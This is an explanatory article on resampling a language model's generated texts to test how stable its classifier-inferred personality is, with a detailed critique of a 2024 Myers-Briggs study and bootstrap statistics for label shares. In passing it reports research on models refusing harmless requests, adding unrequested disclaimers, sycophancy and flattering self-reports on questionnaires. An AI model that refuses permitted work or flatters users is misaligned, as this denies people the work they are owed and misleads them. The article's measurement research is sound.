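# Resampling a language model's texts to test how stable its inferred personality is

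## Inferring a personality from generated text

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Models differ in style, and one may hedge while another is chatty or blunt. Since about 2022, researchers have used tools from personality psychology to describe these differences. One approach is to collect many texts from a model and pass them to a classifier, a separate model that assigns them a personality label or score. Each text written in reply to one prompt is called a *generation*, and all the generations collected from one model under one condition form a *pool*.

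The label depends on which generated texts the classifier receives. To measure how much, some researchers draw many random sets of texts from the pool, classify each set, and report each label's *share*, the fraction of sets that received it. Song, Adachi and colleagues (2024) did this with 100 sets of 50 texts in *Identifying Multiple Personalities in Large Language Models with External Evaluation*.

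### Why one prompt gives many texts

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. A sampling routine picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats for the next token. Suppose that after "The weather today is" the probabilities are 60% for "lovely", 30% for "cold" and 10% for "strange". Ten runs of the prompt will produce "lovely" about six times. Every later choice depends on the earlier ones, so one different pick near the start can change the rest of the text.

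A setting called temperature controls how varied the picks are. The routine raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.2, the value Song and colleagues used, the three weather words have probabilities of about 97%, 3% and 0.01%. At T = 2 they have probabilities of about 47%, 33% and 19%. A low temperature therefore makes the texts in the pool more alike, and a label inferred from that pool may look steadier for that reason alone.

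At temperature 0, the sampling routine always picks the most likely token, which should produce the same text every time but often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0 on Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The texts differed because the server handles requests in batches whose size varies with the load. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, which slightly changes the probabilities. When Thinking Machines switched to routines that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

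Researchers cannot set the temperature on several of the newest commercial models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells users to leave the setting out, and Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 returns an error for any value other than the default. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the setting unless they have switched off the model's reasoning, which GPT-6 Astra does not allow. Researchers studying these models have to accept the amount of variation the provider has chosen, and they can measure it only by generating many texts.

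### Types and traits

Two systems of personality labels recur in this research. The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator sorts people on four either-or dimensions:

- extraversion or introversion (E or I);
- sensing or intuition (S or N), roughly a preference for concrete facts or for patterns and possibilities;
- thinking or feeling (T or F);
- judging or perceiving (J or P), roughly a liking for settled plans or for open options.

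One letter from each makes a type, such as INFJ, and there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 of them.

The Big Five gives continuous scores on five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A typical questionnaire has fifty statements, ten for each trait. The respondent rates every statement from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate), and each trait's score is the average of its ten ratings. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) describes the Big Five as the dominant framework in personality psychology.

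Psychologists mostly prefer the Big Five to Myers-Briggs because personality varies by degree. Most people score near the middle of a Myers-Briggs dimension, with no gap between introverts and extraverts. Someone just on the introverted side therefore gets the same letter as an extreme introvert, but a different letter from someone with almost the same score just across the line. A small change in score on a retest can flip that letter, and the risk builds up over four dimensions. If each letter independently had a 90% chance of staying the same, the whole type would stay the same in only about 66% of retests (0.9⁴). The Big Five traits also emerged from statistical analysis of how people describe themselves and one another, while Myers and Briggs started from Carl Jung's theory of psychological types.

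Song and colleagues chose Myers-Briggs anyway, because they considered a profile of five scores harder to analyse and compare than a single type. A type is convenient for resampling, since 100 sets of texts give 100 labels that are easy to count. But sorting texts into types can exaggerate small differences near a dividing line. If a model's texts lie close to the border between J and P, half the sets may come out INFJ and half INFP. That looks like two personalities, where a continuous score would have shown one cluster near the midpoint.

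### Asking the model, or reading what it writes

Many studies get a personality score for a language model by giving it a questionnaire, which is the obvious method and takes little effort. The prompt contains a statement and a list of possible answers, and asks the model to choose one. The researcher then scores the replies as they would a person's.

Some researchers moved away from questionnaires because the answers depended on the form of the question. Song and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which one model's results changed significantly with the prompt template, and also changed with the order of the answer options. *The Personality Trap* (2026) raises the concern that a model may also treat a questionnaire as an evaluation and give flattering answers.

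The alternative is to let the model write freely, then use a classifier to rate the text. In an early example, *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models*, Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula (2022) studied six models, including GPT-2, GPT-3 and LLaMA. They had each model continue each of the fifty statements from a Big Five questionnaire. Each statement was continued 30 times at temperature 1, giving 1,500 generations per model.

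Karra and colleagues used a classifier that had not been trained on personality data. It relied on a model built to estimate whether one sentence implies another. The first sentence was the generated text, and the second was the template "This response is characterized by", completed with one end of a trait and then with the other, such as extraversion and introversion. They combined the two results into one probability, mapped it onto the questionnaire's 1-to-5 scale, and took the median over all the generations. Median agreeableness ranged from 3.41 for GPT-2 to 4.41 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The reported spreads were 0.73 and 0.93, nearly as large as the difference between the two medians, so a handful of generations could easily have put the models in the wrong order.

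Karra and colleagues also compared the trait scores of GPT-2's output with those of WebText, the collection of web pages it was trained on. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to match another. GPT-2's extraversion scores were 0.048 away from WebText's when it wrote without a prompt, and 0.630 away when it continued the questionnaire statements. Karra and colleagues take this to mean that the statements bring out traits that factual web text leaves hidden. It could equally mean that the statements introduce the traits, which would be a problem for the method. Given "I don't talk a lot.", GPT-2 produced a continuation that began "I'm more of an introvert", and a classifier's score for that sentence largely reflects the prompt.

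Later work has kept the outside rater and varied the writing task. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026), models write a short sentence describing themselves in response to each of 44 Big Five statements, and GPT-4 scores the sentence from 1 to 5. The text is still a self-description. Song and colleagues moved further from the questionnaire by having models write posts about news events and replies to other people's posts. This removes the question about personality, but the prompt still influences the text. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) point out in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* that self-ratings and externally scored answers both begin with a prompt that a researcher designed, and that a minor rewording can shift either score even though the model is unchanged.

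### The bootstrap in ten numbers

The classifier's result comes from one collection of texts, and another collection would have given a somewhat different result. The bootstrap, which the statistician Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, estimates from the existing texts how much the result would vary between collections.

Take ten texts to which a classifier has given these extraversion scores:

2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5

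Their mean is 3.5. We can estimate how far the mean might have moved with ten other texts from the same source by sampling with replacement, which means drawing ten numbers at random from the list and putting each one back before drawing the next. One resample might be 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, with a mean of 3.7, and another might be 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, with a mean of 3.3. Some texts appear more than once in a resample and others are left out; each text has about a 35% chance of being left out. Without replacement, ten draws would always return the same ten numbers, and so the same mean.

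The means of a thousand resamples of this list center on about 3.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.32, and roughly 95% of them fall between 2.9 and 4.1. That range is an estimate of the sampling noise, the variation that comes only from which texts happened to be in the sample.

Resampling uses the ten scores to stand in for the unknown source they came from, so drawing from them imitates drawing from the source. A researcher can recompute a median, a correlation, or the label that a classifier gives to a whole set of texts in the same way. The imitation is only as good as the ten scores are representative of the source. If all ten texts were replies to cheerful prompts, every resample would also consist of replies to cheerful prompts, and the thousand means would be close together but reflect only how the model responds to such prompts.

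### Three questions to keep apart

A report that a model "is an INFJ" in 95 of 100 sets of texts raises three separate questions: whether another batch would get the same label, whether the label is right, and whether the tendency behind it persists in other tasks and at other times.

Resampling helps show whether another batch of texts would get the same personality label. If 95 of 100 random sets of texts from the pool get the same label, it does not depend on a few odd texts. A new pool from the same model, with the same prompts and settings, would probably get that label too, provided the texts in the original pool are reasonably independent.

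Checking whether the label is right requires evidence from outside the pool, because a classifier that treats every exclamation mark as a sign of extraversion will return the same wrong letter for set after set. Language models infer personality only roughly even from human writing, where there are questionnaire scores to check against. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* cites one study in which Big Five scores that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred from Facebook posts correlated at 0.29 to 0.33 with the writers' own questionnaire scores, and another, using ChatGPT-4 on written text, that found correlations of 0.25 to 0.40. A correlation of 0.40 accounts for 16% of the variation between people. Errors in the questionnaires may explain part of the shortfall. For a language model's own personality, there is no such agreed score.

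A language model can answer a questionnaire almost identically every time, yet its answers can carry almost no information about its behaviour. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers, and put each item to 25 models 30 times. The scores barely changed between runs, with correlations of at least 0.965. Contreras then collected 2,500 open-ended replies from the same models and had 151 people rate a sample of them for the same qualities. The self-reports and human ratings correlated at 0.09 on average, with a bootstrap interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Llama 4 Maverick scored slightly below average in guardedness on the questionnaire, but almost two standard deviations above average in the human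 ratings. Only wordiness showed a fair match, at 0.40, and its interval also included zero. Contreras tested questionnaires, so the result does not show that classifiers that read open-ended text have the same problem.

The American Psychological Association's definition of personality, which Song and colleagues quote, refers to "enduring" characteristics and behaviour. Saying that a model has a personality therefore means claiming that it has a *disposition*, a tendency to behave in a certain way across situations and over time. A pool of texts collected under one condition cannot test that claim. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared the questionnaire traits of 12 models with their behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology experiments. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the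 direction that research on humans would predict, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Much of the same team then asked whether the Big Five had been too broad a measure. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models what they intended to do in a specific task, then gave them the task. Within a single conversation, the answers predicted behaviour about as well as people's stated intentions do, with an average correlation of 0.40 across three tasks, which tested risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy (giving way to a user's opinion). Big Five scores still predicted almost nothing. When they put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the link held for honesty but collapsed for sycophancy. They also checked whether each behaviour was consistent from one conversation to another. Implicit bias, which they measured by having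 models pair social groups with good or bad attributes, was almost unchanged. Honesty was partly consistent, and sycophancy was not consistent at all. A model can therefore have a lasting tendency in one behaviour but not in another, so researchers have to test each behaviour for persistence separately.

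## The 2024 study that classified 100 random sets of 50 texts

Song and colleagues asked whether a model's inferred personality stays the same when the model writes in two roles, as a Twitter user posting about the news and as one replying to other people's tweets. They tested ChatGPT and three chat versions of Llama 2, a family of openly available models that Meta released in 2023. The Llama models had 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Much stronger models have since replaced all four, so the labels are now mainly of historical interest. Other researchers can still copy the procedure, though, and several of its details affect what the labels mean.

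### Training the classifier

Song and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on a public dataset from Kaggle, a website for sharing machine-learning data. Each of the 8,675 entries gives one person's Myers-Briggs type and excerpts from their last 50 posts on PersonalityCafe, an internet forum about personality types. The researchers used 81% of the entries for training, 9% for checks during training, and 10%, or about 870 people, for a final test.

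The team fine-tuned Llama2-7B, meaning they trained the finished model further on a narrower task. They built two versions. One used four models, each choosing between the two letters of one Myers-Briggs dimension. The other was a single model that picked one of the 16 types directly. Both read 50 posts at once, because the dataset supplies 50 posts per person. The two versions performed almost equally well, and the team continued with the four-model version because most earlier classifiers had also treated each dimension separately.

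On the test entries, the four models were right 94.0% of the time for E or I, 96.1% for S or N, 93.0% for T or F and 90.0% for J or P, an average of 93.3%. The classifier got the full type, all four letters, right for 81.0% of people. If mistakes on the four dimensions were independent, that figure would be about 76% (0.940 × 0.961 × 0.930 × 0.900), so the mistakes must have fallen partly on the same people. Song and colleagues stress the full-type figure because a classifier with a respectable average per dimension can still get few full types right. The three earlier classifiers they compared averaged between 61% and 78% per dimension, but got only 14% to 38% of full types right.

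Part of this accuracy was easy to achieve because some types are far more common in the dataset than others. *Cognitive Alignment in Personality Reasoning* (2025) reports that it has more than three introverts for every extravert, so a classifier that always answered "introvert" would be right over 75% of the time. *Extending the Abstraction of Personality Types based on MBTI* (2021) found that 21.1% of people in the dataset are INFP, so always answering INFP would give the correct full type for that share. The fine-tuned classifier did much better than either of these fixed answers would. But its 81.0% accuracy applies to members of one forum, where people may mention their own type in their posts, and the study then used the classifier on tweets and text written by language models.

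### Collecting the posts and comments

To prompt the models for posts, Song and colleagues summarised the events described in several thousand news articles from November 2023. They chose recent news so that the models could not repeat tweets from their training data. The system prompt, a general instruction that comes before the user's message, was "Generate a Twitter post". The user's message asked the model to write a tweet about one of the summaries "as a user on Twitter".

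For the comments, they collected 5,000 real tweets from the same month, spread almost evenly over ten topics: Bitcoin, the NFL, music, the Oscars, travel, fashion, food, fitness, gaming and technology. The model had to write a tweet commenting on one of them. They kept both prompts as plain as possible so that the wording would not steer the models towards a particular way of writing.

This produced 4,500 posts and 5,000 comments. The paper does not say explicitly that each model wrote that many, but 5,000 comments on 5,000 tweets suggest that each model answered every tweet once. A pool would then contain single replies to thousands of different prompts.

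All the models ran at temperature 0.2 with a top-p of 0.95 and a maximum length of 200. Like a low temperature, top-p limits variety. The sampling routine keeps the most likely next tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.95, and discards the rest. In the earlier weather example, "lovely" had a probability of 97% at temperature 0.2, so the routine would discard "cold" and "strange" and pick "lovely" every time. With these settings, a model would often write much the same tweet if it received the same prompt again. Most of the variety in each pool therefore probably came from the different news events and tweets in the prompts.

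### Drawing and labelling the sets

The classifier needs 50 texts to return one label. Song and colleagues drew 50 texts at random from a pool, with replacement, and classified them together. They did this 100 times for each model in each role, which gave 100 labels per pool. Pie charts show how often each type came up, with types that appeared fewer than three times grouped as "Others". A summary table gives only the *top label*, the type with the largest share.

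Each of these steps discards information. Suppose the 100 sets came out as 48 INFJ, 45 INFP, 3 ENFJ, 2 INTJ and 2 ISFJ (invented numbers). The pie chart would show INFJ, INFP, a small slice for ENFJ and 4 "Others", and the table would show only INFJ.

In the bootstrap of ten extraversion scores, repeats were common because each resample had as many numbers as the original list. Here, each set has only 50 posts from a pool of 4,500, so about three sets in four contain no repeats, and sampling without replacement would have given almost the same results. Although the 100 sets add up to 5,000 draws, about a third of the posts in the pool would never have been drawn.

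The stated purpose of the 100 draws was to minimise errors from sampling and from the classifier's inaccuracy. Repeated draws reduce sampling error, but they reduce classifier error only where the classifier's mistakes vary from set to set.

### The labels

The top labels were as follows.

| Role | ChatGPT | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | Llama2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing posts | INFJ | ESTJ | ESTJ | ESTJ |
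| Writing comments | INFJ | INFP | INFP | INFJ |

All three Llama models have different labels for posts and comments, with all four letters differing for the two smaller models and three for the largest. Borderline texts could easily flip one letter, but to flip three or four they would have to lie near several dividing lines at once. ESTJ makes up less than 2% of the classifier's training data, so the classifier was not just defaulting to a common type when it labelled the posts. The label evidently depended on something in the Llama posts that was missing from the comments. The three results are not fully independent evidence, though, because the models come from one developer and had similar training.

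Song and colleagues also count ChatGPT as a case of change, although its top label was INFJ in both roles. Its posts were split almost evenly between INFJ and INFP, while INFJ dominated its comments. This is weaker evidence than the Llama results, because the two types differ only in J or P, the dimension where the classifier made the most mistakes, and the posts may have been borderline. The summary table doesn't show the difference in shares. If a few more sets of posts had been classified as INFP, it would have shown ChatGPT switching from INFP to INFJ, even though the texts would have been practically the same.

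Song and colleagues describe the differences between posts and comments as significant, but they report no statistical test, so readers have to judge the size of the differences from the pie charts. That is probably good enough for the Llama models, but a test would have been useful for ChatGPT.

### The comparison with eight celebrities

Song and colleagues conclude that language models, unlike people, show different personalities in different roles. They argue that psychologists' definition of human personality as something enduring may therefore not apply to language models. In their view, researchers have neither an accurate tool for measuring a model's personality nor a suitable definition of it.

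This argument depends on evidence about people, which also serves as a check on the classifier. If human writers' labels also changed between posts and comments, the classifier could be causing the change in the models' labels. Song and colleagues therefore downloaded public posts and comments by eight unnamed celebrities from different fields and put them through the same procedure. They report each celebrity's most frequent type, with the second most frequent in brackets.

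| Celebrity | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| I | INTJ (INFJ) | INTJ (INFJ) |
| II | INFJ (ENFJ) | INFJ (ENFJ) |
| III | INFJ (ENFJ) | INFJ (ENFJ) |
| IV | INFJ (ENFJ) | INFJ (ENFJ) |
| V | INFJ (INFP) | INFJ (INFP) |
| VI | INFJ (INTJ) | ENTJ (ENFJ) |
| VII | INFJ (INFP) | INFJ (INFP) |
| VIII | INFJ (ISFJ) | INFJ (ENFJ) |

Seven of the eight kept their top label, and Celebrity VI changed from INFJ to ENTJ. Song and colleagues take this as confirmation that people have lasting types and that the classifier did not cause the models' inconsistency.

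However, seven of the eight celebrities were labeled INFJ on posts, and six were labeled INFJ on comments. A classifier that returned INFJ for all human tweets would have scored eight out of eight on this check without detecting anything about anyone's personality.

The seven matches are weak evidence. If the comments were shuffled at random among the celebrities, an average of 5.4 of the eight pairs would still have matching top labels, and one shuffle in eight would produce seven matches, as the real pairing did. The only evidence that the top labels tell people apart is Celebrity I, whose top label was INTJ in both roles.

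The second most frequent types are better evidence for the classifier. Six of the eight celebrities have the same first and second types in both roles, in the same order. Random pairing would give about two such matches on average, and six in about one shuffle in 420. So the classifier probably detected something particular to each celebrity. That could be personality, but it could also be vocabulary or subject matter, because an athlete may well write about sport in both posts and comments.

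It isn't clear why INFJ came up so often. *Cognitive Alignment in Personality Reasoning* reports that INFJs and INFPs make up nearly 38% of people in the training data, so a classifier may favour those types when the text is unfamiliar. Celebrities' tweets may also share a polished public manner that resembles INFJs' writing on the forum. Or seven of these eight people may really be INFJs. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it has no questionnaire results for the celebrities.

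Song and colleagues also don't report how many tweets they collected from each celebrity. Sets of 50 drawn from a few hundred tweets would share many texts, and so would tend to get the same label, while sets drawn from thousands of generated texts would share very few. Differences in pool size could therefore make one writer's labels look more stable than another's.

### Role and subject matter changed together

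The models' posts and comments differed in topic and source material as well as role. The posts were about news events from November 2023, while the comments were about the collected tweets' ten topics, most of which concern entertainment and leisure. The prompt for a post included a summary of the news, and the prompt for a comment included a tweet written by a person, which had its own tone.

Either difference could have changed the label. A tweet that restates a news summary will probably contain concrete facts and little emotion, which a classifier might label as sensing and thinking. A reply to someone's holiday photos is more likely to be warm, which it might label as feeling. The Llama models' move from ESTJ on posts to INFP or INFJ on comments fits this pattern, though nobody has checked whether this is the cause. *Prompt-based Personality Profiling* (2024) points out that a human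 writer's posts can also vary in content and tone with mood, current events and the writer's interests at the time.

Subject matter cannot be the whole explanation. ChatGPT presumably received the same news summaries as the Llama models, but the classifier labeled its posts INFJ or INFP. The models must have handled the material differently in a way that affected the classification, so the labels carry some information about the models. But it is unclear from the study how much of the change between posts and comments came from role, subject or the text in the prompt. Measuring that would require posts and comments on the same subjects.

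The celebrity comparison doesn't solve this problem, and may make it worse. A celebrity who posts about music probably also comments on music, so the human writers may have changed role while keeping their subject, whereas the models changed both. If so, people would look more consistent than models for a reason unrelated to personality, even if the classifier were perfect.

Song and colleagues acknowledge two limitations. The classifier makes mistakes, and drawing 100 sets reduces the resulting uncertainty but does not remove it. They also leave an alternative definition of personality for language models to future work. The change of subject matter is arguably a more serious limitation, because it directly affects their main conclusion and a more accurate classifier would not fix it.

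### Later studies of newer models

As of December 2026, no later study appears to have repeated the 100-set procedure on newer models. The closest is *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025), which gave Myers-Briggs labels to 18 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used one prompt for each of the four dimensions and had Claude Opus 4.1 judge the replies. Eleven models were labelled ISTJ, five ESTJ, one ISFJ and one ESTP. The study did not classify repeated sets of replies, so it does not show how often a second set would have produced the same labels.

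None of the 18 models tested by Pei and colleagues got an N, whereas ChatGPT's label in the 2024 study was INFJ in both roles. The two studies used different models and different tasks. Pei and colleagues chose between S and N by asking each model to summarise the key events of the Apollo 11 mission, and the judge counted a chronological list of facts as sensing. They chose between J and P by asking for a three-day travel plan for a new city, and a day-by-day itinerary counted as judging. A model that does what the user asks will usually get an S and a J. Pei and colleagues suggest that the pattern comes from training that rewards clear, logical and decisive answers, which is plausible, but their prompts would favour the same letters even without such training. The news posts in the 2024 study may have favoured S in a similar way.

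Other recent studies support the broader claim that context changes the traits a model appears to have. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, assigned personas to models and found that consistency varied between tasks such as surveys, essays and social media posts, and was higher when the task was more structured. *PTCBENCH* (2026) reports that models' traits were stable under neutral conditions, where results were averaged over five trials, but shifted when the prompt placed the model in a particular location or life event.

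The best evidence about how role affects a newer model's apparent personality comes from Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-5.2 take part in ten-turn conversations as a chat partner, or as a salesperson or customer in an electronics shop. Some prompts also specified a Big Five trait or a style of expression. They generated 20 conversations for every combination, and a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the traits that GPT-5.2 appeared to show. Across conversations with and without an instruction to be highly open, role accounted for an estimated 42% of the variation in openness scores, and the instruction for only 25%.

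Comparing the three roles also partly separates the effect of role from that of setting, because the salesperson and the customer have opposite roles in the same shop. When the prompt specified no trait or style, Nagao and colleagues found that both seemed more conscientious and less open than the chat partner. Since both shop roles showed these differences, at least part of the effect probably came from the topic of conversation.

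## What the label shares measure, and how set size and number of draws change them

Song and colleagues found that INFJ dominated the labels of ChatGPT's comments when their classifier read 50 comments at a time. INFJ would probably have had a smaller share if the classifier had read the same comments 10 at a time. A label share depends on what the model wrote, but also on how many texts go into each set, how many sets the researcher draws, and how many texts are available.

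### The procedure

Call the number of texts in the pool n, the number in each set m, and the number of sets B. The procedure is then:

1. Generate a pool of n texts with one model under one condition.
2. Draw m texts from the pool at random, with replacement.
3. Give the m texts to the classifier together, and record the label and any score behind it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until B sets have labels.
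5. For each label, divide the number of sets that received it by B.

The label share estimates the probability that a random set of texts will get a particular label, which is fixed for a given pool and set size. If J has a share of 76%, then about 76% of all possible sets of m texts from this pool would get a J. This doesn't mean that 76% of the texts look like a J wrote them, or that there is a 76% chance that the model "is" a J.

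B, n and m each contribute a different kind of noise. Because B is finite, a second run of 100 draws from the same pool will give slightly different shares. Because n is finite, the pool is only a sample of what the model could have written, and a new pool would give different shares even with unlimited draws. Labels vary between sets only because m is finite. If each set contained very many texts, the sets from one pool would have much the same content, and nearly all would get the same label. Increasing B or n makes the share more accurate, but increasing m changes the quantity that the share estimates.

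### How the share depends on set size

A classifier might score each text on a scale from P to J, average the scores in a set, and return J if the average is above a threshold and P if it is below. *Analyzing Bagging* (Bühlmann and Yu, 2002) analyzes a rule of this kind, and its mathematics also applies to label shares.

Let d be the distance from the threshold to the pool's mean score, in standard deviations of single-text scores. With d = 0.1, the mean score is barely on the J side. If the scores have a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, 46% of the texts are on the P side.

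The average of m random texts varies less than a single text does, because high and low scores partly cancel out. Its standard deviation is smaller by a factor of √m. Measured in these smaller units, the pool mean is d√m above the threshold. When m is reasonably large, the set averages have a roughly normal distribution whatever the distribution of the single scores, so

share of J ≈ Φ(d√m)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls less than z standard deviations above its mean. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%. For d = 0.1 and m = 50, d√m is 0.71 and the share is 76%.

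| Distance of pool mean from threshold (d) | m = 10 | m = 50 | m = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 56% | 64% | 76% |
| 0.1 | 62% | 76% | 92% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 92% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

In the row for d = 0.1, the share rises from 62% to 92% as the set size m increases, although the model and its texts stay the same. Two researchers studying the same posts could therefore reach different conclusions, with one reporting a shaky preference for J and the other a firm one. Quadrupling m has the same effect on the share as doubling d. Because a high share may come from either a model that leans strongly towards J or a classifier that reads a lot of text at once, a share means little unless the researcher also reports m.

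A full Myers-Briggs type combines four letters, so its share is lower than that of any single letter. If each letter has a share of 76% and the four vary independently, the top type appears in 33% of sets (0.76⁴). Each of the four types that differ from it by one letter appears in about 10.5%, so together they appear more often than the top type. The top type's share would be 72% with sets of 200 and 15% with sets of 10. A pie chart with many thin slices can therefore come from a model whose writing is perfectly steady but fairly close to the middle on all four dimensions.

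The formula can reproduce the near-even split between INFJ and INFP in ChatGPT's posts. Suppose the pool mean is 0.33 standard deviations from the threshold on each of the three dimensions where the two types match, and exactly on the threshold between J and P. Each shared letter then comes up in about 99% of sets of 50. INFJ and INFP get about 48.5% each, and all the other types together get 3%.

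This split could come from posts that all lie near the border between J and P, or from a pool in which half the posts are strongly J and half strongly P, because random sets would mix the two kinds and their averages would still fall around the threshold. The formula uses only the mean and standard deviation of the scores, so the label shares can't distinguish one middling style from two opposite ones. To find out whether a model has "multiple personalities" within one role, a researcher has to look at the distribution of scores for single texts or small groups of texts.

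The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much ChatGPT changed between posts and comments. If J came up in, say, 90% of the sets of comments, d was about 0.18, so a shift of less than a fifth of a standard deviation would have been enough to turn an even split into a clear majority. With sets of 10, the same shift would have raised the share of J from 50% to only 72%.

### Where the formula breaks down

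Song and colleagues' classifier reads all 50 posts together and can combine them in whatever way it learned in training, rather than calculating an average in this way. The formula will be a reasonable approximation if each post shifts the result slightly, but not if a few unusual posts determine the label.

Suppose that one post in 100 describes a detailed plan, and that the classifier returns J whenever a set contains at least one such post. It returns J for about 10% of sets of 10 posts, 40% of sets of 50 and 87% of sets of 200, so the top label changes from P to J between 50 and 200 posts. This can't happen when the classifier averages over the posts, because a larger set then only increases the share of the label that was already ahead.

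If a classifier accepts sets of different sizes, a researcher can check whether it averages over the texts. The researcher finds the shares at two or three values of m, converts each share back to its value of z, and divides by √m. The results should agree, as they do for shares of 62%, 76% and 92% at 10, 50 and 200 texts, which all give d = 0.1. If they differ by more than the noise in the shares, the classifier is doing something other than averaging.

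The normal approximation is poor when sets are small and the scores are very lopsided. The formula also assumes that the classifier always gives the same set the same label. A language model used as a judge may not, and its inconsistency would bring the shares closer together.

The calculation for four letters also assumes that they vary independently. But all four come from the same texts, and a set with many emotional posts might shift the result towards both F and P. If the four letters always changed together, the top type would have a share of 76% rather than 33%. Real classifiers probably fall somewhere in between, which is a good reason to report the share of each letter as well as the share of each type.

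### Noise from the pool and noise from the draws

The mean score of a pool differs from the mean of everything the model might have written under the same conditions. If the texts are independent of one another, the typical difference (the standard error) is 1/√n standard deviations of a single text, or 0.015 for a pool of 4,500. Suppose the model's true d is 0.1. About 95% of such pools would then have a d between 0.071 and 0.129, and at m = 50 their shares of J would be between about 69% and 82%. The same calculation for other pool sizes gives these ranges:

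| Texts in the pool (n) | Range of J's share in 95% of pools |
|---|---|
| 50 | 11% to over 99% |
| 500 | 53% to 91% |
| 4,500 | 69% to 82% |
| 50,000 | 74% to 78% |

These ranges assume an unlimited number of draws, so drawing more sets cannot narrow them. Replies to the same prompt tend to be similar, which makes the true ranges wider.

At the smallest pool size, a researcher with a classifier that reads 50 texts might generate exactly 50 and resample them 100 times. Bühlmann and Yu show that when each resample is as large as the original sample and the true mean is exactly on the threshold, the share is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100%. So in one study out of five, either J or P would have a share of at least 90%, although the model leaned neither way. Drawing 100,000 sets from those 50 texts would only measure the misleading share more precisely.

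Hesterberg (2014) warns against this mistake in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*. The means of resamples are centred on the mean of the original sample, not on the mean of the population it came from, so averaging any number of them gives back the original estimate with a little random noise added. Hesterberg concludes that the bootstrap is for measuring how accurate an estimate is, not for improving it. Song and colleagues' gain over a single set of 50 posts came from having a pool of thousands. Drawing repeatedly let them use that pool with a classifier that could read only 50 posts at once.

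Mentch and Hooker (2014), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Random Forests via Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Tests*, give a formula that separates the two kinds of noise. They were studying averages of decision trees, each built on a random subset of the data, but a label share is also an average over random subsets, with each set counting as 1 if it gets the label and 0 if it doesn't. In the notation used here, their result is

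variance of the share ≈ m²ζ₁/n + ζₘ/B

Here ζₘ is the variance of the result for a single set, which is p(1 − p) when the label's true share is p. ζ₁ is the covariance between the results for two sets that share exactly one text, and it measures how much a single text can influence the label. B appears only in the second term, so more draws shrink that term but do not change the pool's contribution.

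For the threshold classifier with a share of 76%, m = 50 and n = 4,500, the pool contributes a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points. With B = 100, the draws contribute another 4.3 points, and the total is 5.4 because the variances add. Raising B to 1,000 reduces the total to 3.5 points, and raising it to 2,500 reduces it to 3.4. Almost all the error then comes from the pool, and halving the pool's contribution would take about 18,000 texts.

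Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes a similar division for language model benchmarks. Some of the noise in a score comes from the model answering the same question differently each time, and some comes from the choice of questions. Averaging repeated answers reduces only the first part. In one of Wang's examples, two models get 50 and 52 out of the same 100 true-or-false questions right. Even if each model always answered a given question the same way, the number correct would vary with a standard deviation of about 5 from one set of 100 questions to another, so a lead of two is not reliable. Repeating the test with the same questions would not reveal this variation, because the scores would be the same every time.

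More draws can still be worthwhile when the noise from the draws is larger than the noise from the pool of texts. When Wang compared training checkpoints of two models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, the noise from the choice of questions was about one-sixth as large as the noise from the answers. Averaging 36 answers to each question would therefore make the two equal, and further answers, however many, would reduce the total error by less than a third. In the example of the 76% share, the noise from the draws equals the pool noise at about 170 draws.

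### Drawing fewer texts than the pool contains

An ordinary bootstrap draws as many items as there are in the original sample, as in the example with ten extraversion scores. Drawing sets of m = 50 from a pool of n = 4,500 is an *m-out-of-n bootstrap*. Bickel, Götze and van Zwet (1997), in *Resampling Fewer Than n Observations*, point out that these smaller resamples show how a result would vary between samples of size m, rather than size n as in the ordinary bootstrap.

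Statisticians who draw resamples of size m usually still want to know about samples of size n. They choose a statistic that behaves similarly at both sizes once properly scaled, then use the smaller resamples to approximate the larger samples. Researchers who report label shares do not scale them this way, so the shares apply only to sets of m texts.

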